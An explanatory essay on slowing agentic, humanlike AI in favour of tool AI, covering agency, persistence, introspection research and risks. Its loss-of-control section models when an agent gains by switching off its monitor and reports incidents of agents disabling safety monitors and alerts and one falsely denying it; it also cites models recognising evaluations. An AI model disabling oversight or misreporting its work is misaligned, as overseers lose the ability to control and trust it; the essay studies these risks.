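# Slowing humanlike AI while advancing tool AI: whether research can be steered, and how

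## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers and campaigners want to change the direction of AI research rather than halt it. They would slow work on systems that pursue goals, keep memory and identity from one task to the next, and model themselves, and speed up work on powerful tools that people direct. "Humanlike" is a convenient label for the first kind of system, but it is slightly misleading because it has nothing to do with skill. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biochemist is not humanlike in this sense, but a mediocre assistant would be if it kept its own to-do list, worked through it overnight and tracked what it could and could not do.

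The proposal raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is coherent, which depends on whether anyone can tell the two kinds of system apart and whether favouring one would lower the risk of harm. The second is whether it is enforceable, which depends on whether any law, price or professional norm could restrain the use of agents despite demand for them. Agents are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal with little human direction. The answers can differ. A government might draw a sensible line that it cannot enforce, or it might precisely enforce a limit on computing power that does not separate tools from agents.

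Agents that work for hours or days are ordinary products in late 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that they had become available on a $20-a-month plan, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching apartment listings. Steering research would therefore mean restricting products already on sale as well as choosing what to build next.

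### Differential development

The proposal builds on an older and more general idea, differential development, which means deliberately slowing risky technologies and speeding up protective or safer ones so that they arrive in a better order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

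Bostrom wrote that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some dangers, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal for others, such as tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people could still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many powers had the means of attack. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

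The same paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth speeding up. Bostrom granted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but argued that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway and that an early superintelligence could help with the others. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls this passage remarkable and suspects that few people today would classify superintelligence that way. Nielsen also wonders how much such classifications reflect the worries of their time. In 2002, nanotechnology was a more prominent public fear than superintelligence.

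Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restated the principle with more weight on existential risk. In this version, people should slow technologies that raise that risk and speed up those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. Betz's (2017) outline of the book's argument, in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives the principle as a reason for slowing machine superintelligence, but also lists a reason against slowing it. So within twelve years, Bostrom used the same principle to support both speeding up and slowing down superintelligence. The principle doesn't specify which technologies are dangerous, so whoever applies it has to decide.

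*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, more modest version: changing the relative timing of innovations to reduce one specific risk. This works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and shift its schedule. Its model case is low-emission energy. The paper counts substitutes, defences and safety measures among the things worth advancing. The AI proposal fits best as a substitute, because its supporters hope that good tools will do much of the work for which people would otherwise buy agents.

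### How developers build a current system

A rule about agents has to apply to something specific, such as a training run, a piece of software, or a published file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make these things in stages.

The central component is a neural network, a mathematical structure made of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training software, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure.

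In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, software feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and scores its predictions of what comes next. Given the words "The night train from Paris arrives in", the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the continuation in the real text too low a probability, the software adjusts the weights to raise it. Predicting well across billions or trillions of examples requires a good deal of grammar, geography and arithmetic, which the network learns in the process. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but which developers have not yet trained to be a useful assistant.

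Researchers use the word "compute" both for those chips and for the amount of calculation they perform. Aguirre (2025) estimated in *Keep the Future Human* that training the leading models of that time took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes an attempt, a person or an automatic checker scores it, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use human ratings to bring a model's answers into line with what people prefer. For mathematics and programming, a checker can often do the scoring alone, by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the code. Developers can also use this method for long tasks, for example by letting a model take fifty steps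 to repair a program, scoring only whether the program works at the end, and reinforcing the steps that led there. This kind of training favours outputs that bring about a result, whereas pretraining favours outputs that match a text. That difference is often central to disputes about whether AI systems have goals.

A model on its own takes in text or images, produces an output and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and connects it to other programs. The scaffold sends the model a goal, a list of available commands and the notes so far. If the model outputs a command to search the web, for example, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the notes and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or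 money.

The weights normally stay fixed throughout. In a design like this, an agent can remember Monday's work on Tuesday because the scaffold feeds a file back into the model. A model is therefore different from a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

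When a company releases a model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The same survey points out that a developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Users can also write their own scaffold, turning a model released for answering questions into the core of an agent.

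### One request, two systems

Suppose someone types: "Plan four days in Lisbon in May for two people, for under $2,000."

A tool returns an itinerary and stops. The model draws on what it learned in training about geography, transport and food, and perhaps adds current fares from a web search. It doesn't book seats or rooms itself, so the person reads the plan, asks for a later flight than the six o'clock one, and then pays on the airline's website.

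With an agent, the same sentence starts the loop. The model divides the goal into steps, the scaffold opens travel sites and collects prices, and the model then discards most of the options and fills in the booking form for one that remains. Products on sale can nearly do this. *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI lists making travel arrangements among its agent's tasks. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the agents can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that US subscribers to the $20 plan can complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

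The table follows the Lisbon trip through both systems, with the agent set to ask before it spends money.

| Step | With a tool | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set dates, budget and wishes | Person | Person |
| Grant access to accounts and payment | Not needed | Person, often once for many tasks |
| Decide where to look and what to rule out | Person, with suggestions from the tool | Agent |
| Choose the flight and hotel | Person | Agent selects, person approves |
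| Pay | Person | Agent, after approval |
| Respond when the airline moves the flight | Person notices and asks again | Agent notices and proposes a new booking |

In the right-hand column, the person still decides, but at fewer points and with less information. They approve one booking after the agent has already rejected the dozens of others.

Sometimes even the first row does not apply. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nobody asked the agent to look at that television, and the user's only decision about the refund is whether to approve the request.

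How close an AI assistant is to a tool depends heavily on its settings. The same weights could underlie an assistant that asks permission before every click, which is nearly a tool, and one that has a card number and no duty to ask, which is far from being one. Aguirre therefore describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, with many products in between.

### Who wants the steering, and who doubts it

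The best-known scientific supporter is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped lay the foundations of modern AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announces a non-profit research organisation, he asks whether it is still wise to imitate humans as machines approach human competence, and whether it is reasonable to make AI increasingly agentic without understanding the consequences. His alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict without acting, and would keep no memory between questions.

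Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, objects instead to the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. He wants governments to block it with measures that include legal caps on compute. His alternative is "Tool AI", a term explained in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Under his definition, people must stay centrally involved and must not hand over the important decisions. If a system acts by itself, its makers must supply a guarantee, meaning a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe the number. This definition allows some narrow, well-contained agents. In its more common and stricter sense, tool AI means a system that returns answers, predictions or designs and leaves the decision to act to a person.

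Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, objects more to how a system presents itself than to what it can do. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) wrote, "We must build AI for people, not to be people." He worries that users will come to believe in a machine's inner life and campaign for its rights. Some labour economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson, have a similar preference because they are concerned about jobs and wages. They want developers to aim for technology that makes workers more productive instead of technology that replaces them.

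Bengio's and Aguirre's proposals are both cases of differential development because they concern the order in which kinds of AI are developed. Neither asks for a permanent prohibition. Bengio hopes a trustworthy predictor could later serve as the foundation for safe agents, and Aguirre would allow more independent systems once science and government are ready for them.

The doubters have less in common. Bostrom's 2002 remark about commercially valuable technologies is an early statement of the view that prevention is futile, though Nielsen finds it too dismissive of partial bans. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that leaders of the big laboratories often share Bengio's concerns, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, does not accept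 that today's systems pose catastrophic risks.

Others think delay could do harm, because the world may need very capable AI to protect it from other dangers. Bostrom held this view in 2002. Nielsen now finds a version of it at least plausible, and calls the prospect unsettling.

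## Agency, persistence and self-modelling as separate properties

Bengio worries mainly about AI that pursues goals, and Suleyman about AI that appears to have an inner life. A rule written to address one of these concerns could easily fail to cover the other, because a trading program can pursue profit without any representation of itself, and a chatbot can describe its feelings without being able to do anything except talk.

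Agency is goal-seeking behaviour. Persistence means keeping memory, goals or identity from one task or session to the next. Self-modelling means representing one's own abilities, situation and internal states, and using that to guide behaviour. Systems have each property to different degrees, so anyone hoping to limit these properties has to decide which to limit and how much of each to allow.

### What agency consists of

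*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero, breaks agency down further into three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Under this definition, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

Affordances are the actions a system can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. A system has greater affordances the more actions it can take and the more those actions matter.

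Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that brings them about. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A program that learns to label photographs by matching the labels in its training data doesn't favour "cat" over "dog". If its designers count every mistake about cats double, it has a very small preference by this definition. Fornasiere and colleagues classify a pretrained language model as not goal-directed, like the original photo-labeller, because its training only rewards matching the text. They add that reinforcement learning or a scaffold can easily give it goals. So can a suitable prompt, because the model imitates people who were pursuing goals when they wrote the training text.

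Intelligence, in this scheme, is the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and to reason with it.

The practical claim is that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the risk. Without affordances, a highly intelligent system cannot affect the world, even if it has firm goals. If it has affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them in one direction rather than another. Reducing intelligence also helps, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests confining an AI's knowledge to one specialised field. The paper also mentions partial measures, such as letting a system plan only a short way ahead. LawZero's design keeps the intelligence and limits goals and affordances.

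The claim is convincing when a pillar is completely absent, but that is rare. Any system whose answers people read has some influence on the world through those people. The second case also leaves out the user. If a user can supply a goal in one sentence of a prompt, they can turn a model that has a bank login but no goals into an agent.

### A number for goal-directedness

Comparing how goal-directed two systems are requires a way to measure goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a thing when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. The paper measures goal-directedness by how much a supposed goal improves the prediction.

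Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse can see which, and it moves one way or the other. The calculation begins with a candidate goal, here worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Next comes a family of imaginary mice that all pursue this goal with different levels of competence, each behaving as randomly as its success rate allows. For two options the family has a simple formula:

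P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β measures the imaginary mouse's competence. When β is zero, the mouse is equally likely to go either way, and as β grows, it heads for the cheese almost every time. The last step is to find the imaginary mouse in the family that best predicts the real one, average the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the real mouse's moves, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

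With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits, and for a mouse that makes the better choice a fraction p of the time it is

score = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that goes there half the time scores 0, because the cheese tells an observer nothing about its movements. At 90% the best-fitting β is about 1.1 and the score is about 0.53. One wrong turn in ten therefore costs nearly half the score, since the measure penalises confident predictions heavily when they fail. At 80%, the case that MacDermott and colleagues work through, the score is 0.28 bits. (They use natural logarithms, which makes it 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.)

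A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because an aversion predicts behaviour just as well as a liking does. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable. The score is always zero for an outcome the system cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues also ran small experiments in a grid with a cliff along one edge. When they widened the target area, a perfect player's goal-directedness score for that target fell. More routes now led to the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the player had been aiming for it.

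The biggest limitation is that the result depends on what the investigator chooses to measure. A system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of responding in exactly that way. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Investigators must also be able to run alternative behaviours in the same environment, and a score from one set of situations may not hold in another.

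There is a further problem with using behaviour as the evidence, which is that a clumsy system with a firm goal looks much like a skilled one with a weak goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has:

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

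Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is 2/3.

The experiment used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and a measuring command with a typical error of a tenth of the height. Models could repeat a measurement any number of times. Everitt and colleagues first tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on the separate parts of each job, such as estimating one block's height. They then simulated how well each model would do on the whole job if it did the parts as well as it had in those tests.

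Most models fell short, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that are far behind current ones, so the scores are out of date. The finding that a model can have an ability without fully using it to pursue a goal, and that researchers can measure the gap, should last. However, the method tests only how models pursue the goal in the prompt, not any goals that training may have unintentionally given them.

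### Whether goals are in the system or in the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only describes how well a formal model the investigator chose fits a system.

Their best argument is that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or cheese to eat later. Its path through the maze fits all of these, and ruling out one leaves indefinitely many others. They also consider two mice who can see each other's choices. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Real AI systems work among people and other programs, so their situation is more like that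 of the two mice. Looking inside the system doesn't obviously help, because anyone who trains a detector on the internals of "goal-directed" networks must first decide which networks count as goal-directed.

MacDermott and colleagues had conceded part of this. They describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. But a measurement can depend on a choice of description without being arbitrary. Speed limits can be enforced even though speed depends on a frame of reference. Two investigators who disagree about Dennett can still run the same calculation and get the same number once they fix the goal and the setting. A coarse description of the goal is often enough. If a coding agent works to keep its access to a server, the operator has a problem whether the goal is access today or access in general.

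Another reply is to look for internal structure that fits the behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a text version of a maze. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. The probes recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the target, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A mistaken move can therefore be a sensible step based on a faulty map, which an observer could not tell from the path alone.

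Another result from the same mazes also supports Rajcic and Søgaard. When Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door for it to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had a second goal of collecting keys or was making errors because keys usually matter in such puzzles.

The probes found a map and a plan in one fairly small model, after the researchers had told it where to go. This counts against the view that goals are only a convenient description applied by an outside observer, although the probes did not find a goal itself. A more modest version of the observer view still seems right, which is that a goal-directedness score means little unless the goal and environment are specified with it.

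### Persistence

Products often combine several kinds of persistence, and the differences matter because their effects are so unlike each other.

The simplest form of persistence is memory of facts. For example, a scaffold stores a note that the user is allergic to peanuts and adds it to the model's input next week. A standing goal is an instruction that stays in force after the conversation ends and leads to action without a new request, as in OpenAI's example of watching apartment listings. Stable identity means that something counts as the same individual across sessions, perhaps because it keeps a name, a character or a set of commitments.

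A system can have agency, persistence or self-modelling without the other two. A recipe assistant can store a user's allergy for years and do nothing until someone asks for a recipe. A scheduled program can run the same search every morning and store only the instruction. A customer-service bot can use the same name and manner with everyone while keeping no record of the people it talks to.

Identity is the hardest to define because the things that might constitute it can change independently. When a company replaces the model behind a companion app, the weights change while the name and stored memories stay the same. A single set of weights may also serve millions of people, each with a different file of memories. A user who feels that a companion has changed and an engineer who checks whether a harmful goal survived the update are asking about different things, so they may reasonably disagree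 about whether it is the same system.

Persistence varies in how long information or goals last, how much is kept, and whether a person can read and erase it. Notes in a file are easy to inspect, but if a company trains its next model on old conversations, some of their content passes into the weights, where nobody can delete it line by line. Standing goals need the closest attention in the debate about agents because they extend agency over time. Bengio and colleagues' plan for keeping agency from emerging in a predictor includes "no persistent internal or external recurrence", which roughly means that nothing from one run feeds back into the next.

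### Self-modelling: internal states

Language models produce fluent statements about their own thoughts, but the statements alone prove very little, since the training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for taking such a report seriously:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
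- That dependence runs inside the network, and not through the model reading its own earlier output.
- The network represents the state as a state of its own, which takes more than an impulse to say "love" turning into the word "love".

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model could detect a concept planted in its activations. Lindsey first recorded the activations as the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern associated with bread. Lindsey did this for 50 words, then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one, while adding a pattern to its activations. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, first affirmed an injection, and then named the concept.

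Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection location and strength. With nothing injected, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. The injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. Success depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked, without that explanation, whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 trials in 50 suggested awareness of the injection. Lindsey presents only indirect evidence for the fourth condition and calls the ability highly unreliable.

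Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose a simpler explanation, that the models detect something odd without detecting anything about themselves. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task. In the new trials, both often mislabelled the strange prompts as injections, and they couldn't distinguish the two even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the available answers. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey used, so the objection is unproven for those models.

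Work on the mechanism suggests that the ability is real, but not that it is deep. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage circuit. Early features respond to disturbances in many directions and switch off later features that otherwise produce the answer "no". The pretrained version of the model lacks this circuit and reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. This is more than guessing, but Singh and colleagues' explanation would also roughly predict a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance.

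Models do much better when they only have to locate a disturbance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B, pretrained but not trained as an assistant, was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. A simple probe reading the same network got 99.1%, and a probe got 37.2% even in a network with random weights. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace that later layers can pick up, so finding it doesn't require a general ability to inspect one's own processing. The model's accuracy also depended on the layer, falling to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues made the change six layers deeper.

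### Self-modelling: behaviour and situation

An AI system's ability to predict its own behaviour would be a more useful kind of self-knowledge for anyone supervising it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to measure how often models misbehaved or made mistakes under various conditions, then asked each model to predict its own rates. One such rate was how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. The study covered 12 model configurations from six labs, including some models both with and without extended reasoning.

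| What produced the prediction | Correlation with the model's real behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

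A correlation of 1 would mean perfect tracking, and 0 would mean none. The models evidently had a fair idea of how AI assistants behave, but almost no additional knowledge of which assistant they were. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering.

Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowing one's own states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognize without watching themselves eat. The paper also describes how a language model can work out its own "temperature", the setting for how random its word choices are, from a sentence it has just written. This isn't privileged access, because a different model can do it equally well from the same sentence.

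Training might create such access, but the results conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour. The results suggested that the model drew on information its behaviour alone didn't reveal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two small models, in which each model predicted itself no better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data.

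Current models look strongest at knowing their own situation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each closed family, the newest model did best.

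That score measures skill at reading transcripts, which isn't quite self-modelling. The skill becomes self-modelling when a model applies it to its own situation and acts on the result. Li and colleagues mention signs of this, including a report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on scheming tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it.

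### Seven systems compared

The scores below are judgements of how typical versions of seven systems fit these definitions. An unusual product could easily score a level higher or lower.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence | Persistence | Self-modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Low | High | High, narrow | None | None |
| Protein-structure predictor | Low | None | High, narrow | None | Low |
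| Pretrained language model | Low | None as a predictor | High, broad | None | Low |
| The same model called in a loop | Medium to high | Medium | High, broad | Medium | Low |
| Companion chatbot with memory | Low | Low to medium | High, broad | High | Low |
| Self-driving car | High, narrow | High | High, narrow | Low | Medium |
| Team of coding agents working for days | High | High | High, broad | High | Medium |

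A high goal-directedness score does not by itself show that a system is dangerous. A chess engine that always found the best of 30 legal moves would score about 4.9 bits per move on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, far more than any mouse in a corridor. It would still be harmless, because it can only move chess pieces. This example is the clearest support for LawZero's claim about removing a pillar.

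The protein predictor comes closest to the ideal tool. It gets a "low" for self-modelling because some predictors estimate how reliable each part of their answer is, which is a very limited representation of their own abilities.

The two language-model rows describe a model with the same weights. The loop adds a goal, some commands and a file of notes, which raises the scores for affordances, goal-directedness and persistence but not the other two. The weights of a published model therefore don't determine on their own how agentic it will be.

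The companion's agency score depends on what counts as an action. It can't spend money or run code, but it can influence one person's moods and decisions for years. If its maker trained it to keep people talking, it also has a goal. Its persistence consists mostly of retained facts and a stable character. It talks about itself a lot, but its self-modelling score is low because Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to treat that talk as self-knowledge.

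A self-driving car never talks about itself, but it has to represent its own width, speed and braking distance, and whether its sensors are working. This kind of self-modelling is ordinary engineering and has nothing to do with an inner life.

The coding team's persistence comes from the project's task list and code, which survive for days even though individual agents may start with a blank context and finish within minutes. A rule against memory in individual agents would therefore not affect the team's persistence.

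### Removing one property at a time

The properties appear to be separable in principle, since the table includes some systems with strong goals and no memory, and others with memory but no strong goals. Removing one from an existing system may still be difficult, though some are much easier to remove than others.

An agent's affordances and persistence are mostly in its scaffold, so an operator can disconnect the email account or delete the notes, then check that they are gone. This makes the agent less useful, because an agent that forgets everything overnight can't finish a week's work unless a person keeps notes for it.

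Goal-directedness is harder to remove because much of it is in the weights. Taking away the scaffold leaves whatever reinforcement learning trained into them. Going back to the pretrained model doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a prompt can bring out goal-seeking by imitation.

Self-modelling may be the hardest of the three properties to remove, because it is easy to mistake hiding it for removing it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma initially detected 10.8% of injected concepts. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training the model to decline had apparently suppressed the reports while leaving much of the ability in place. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found signs of an injection in a model's internal word probabilities while the model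 denied it in its answers. Training a model never to talk about its inner states would address some of Suleyman's concerns about how AI presents itself, but might not change what the network represents.

It may also be impossible to remove all self-modelling from a system that does long tasks. An agent working for several days has to keep track of what it has finished, which commands it can use, how much money is left and when to ask for help. Even in the small block experiment, deciding whether to measure again requires estimating how wrong the current measurement might be.

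Most of this is bookkeeping, though, and can happen outside the model. A scaffold can record completed steps and enforce a spending limit, and a separate program can run the tests. Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model given a record of another model's past behaviour predicted that model better than the model predicted itself from the same record (0.28 against 0.19). If that holds for long projects, an independent checker with a good log could replace much of what introspection might otherwise provide. None of these experiments removed a self-model from a working agent to see which tasks then failed, so the case rests on argument for now. That argument suggests that long tasks need an up-to-date record of the system's progress and limits, but gives no reason to think they need anything like Lindsey's fourth condition.

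## Four reasons to slow humanlike cognition

A supporter of slowing humanlike AI might fear losing control of it, making something that can suffer, misleading its users, or weakening the position of workers. These fears often occur together, but they rest on different premises, so someone can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### Loss of control

A system that pursues almost any goal is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its access to money and computers, and keeps its instructions unchanged. Each of these can therefore become a subgoal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made it widely known. The argument assumes that the system ranks plans by how well they serve its goal, can predict that people might interrupt it, and has some means of preventing them, but not that it is malicious or fears death.

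Suppose an agent scores 100 for finishing a job, and there is a 10% chance that a monitor will flag something and a person will stop the work. Leaving the monitor alone gives an expected score of 90. If switching it off costs 1 point in effort, that plan scores 99, so a system that only compares scores will choose it. In general, interference pays whenever

chance of interruption × value of the goal > cost of interfering

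Developers can train in a penalty for switching off the monitor. With a penalty of 20, switching it off scores only 79, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the job is worth 1,000, switching it off scores 979, compared with 900 for leaving it on. With these numbers, the penalty stops working once the job is worth more than 210.

OpenAI disclosed several similar incidents in 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports the first batch under a new disclosure framework, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two more from October, both during internal coding jobs. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. The other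 removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

OpenAI said it had not yet determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The chat-app case fits the first explanation fairly well, since an agent that reads "send no messages" too literally might also silence alerts. The false denial is harder to explain as excess zeal, although an agent can also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did.

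Comparing how often agents remove monitors that keep them from finishing a task with how often they remove monitors that have no bearing on it could help settle the matter. If the rates are similar, carelessness is the better explanation. If agents mainly remove the monitors that block them, the subgoal argument gains support. Reading the agents' written reasoning may not be enough. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

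Other companies have similar incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluator, draws 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The counts depend on what each company chose to publish, so they can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI said in a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

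Suleyman thinks the fear draws too much on science fiction. In his view, deception and runaway self-improvement don't appear by themselves, because developers must first build in memory, apparent motives, goal-setting and loops for self-learning. A narrower objection is that commercial agents mostly have small, short-term goals. An agent with an hour to repair a test gains little from surviving until next year. Language models may also rank plans too inconsistently for the argument to apply, since they often failed to use their full abilities in Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests.

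But developers are building most of what is on Suleyman's list, because customers want it. And when an agent removes its monitor, oversight fails even if the removal was a mistake. The incidents are weak evidence for the subgoal argument and fairly good evidence that agents with broad permissions can escape supervision. They also support running the monitor somewhere the agent has no permission to edit, which is a less drastic remedy than slowing research.

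### Moral status

People might also wrong the machines. In *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He calls this "synthetic phenomenology", where phenomenology means what experiences are like for whoever has them.

Metzinger starts from the premise that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. He argues that conscious machines could eventually far outnumber humans, so the added suffering could be enormous and impossible to reverse. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as brains. He concludes that taking such a large risk blindly is unethical. His proposal includes research to reduce this ignorance, and the results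 might justify lifting the ban early or extending it.

Metzinger lists four conditions that any system must meet before it can suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- Some of its states have negative value for it, meaning that it wants them to end.
- It can't recognise its self-model as a model. Metzinger compares this to looking through a window without being able to look at the glass.

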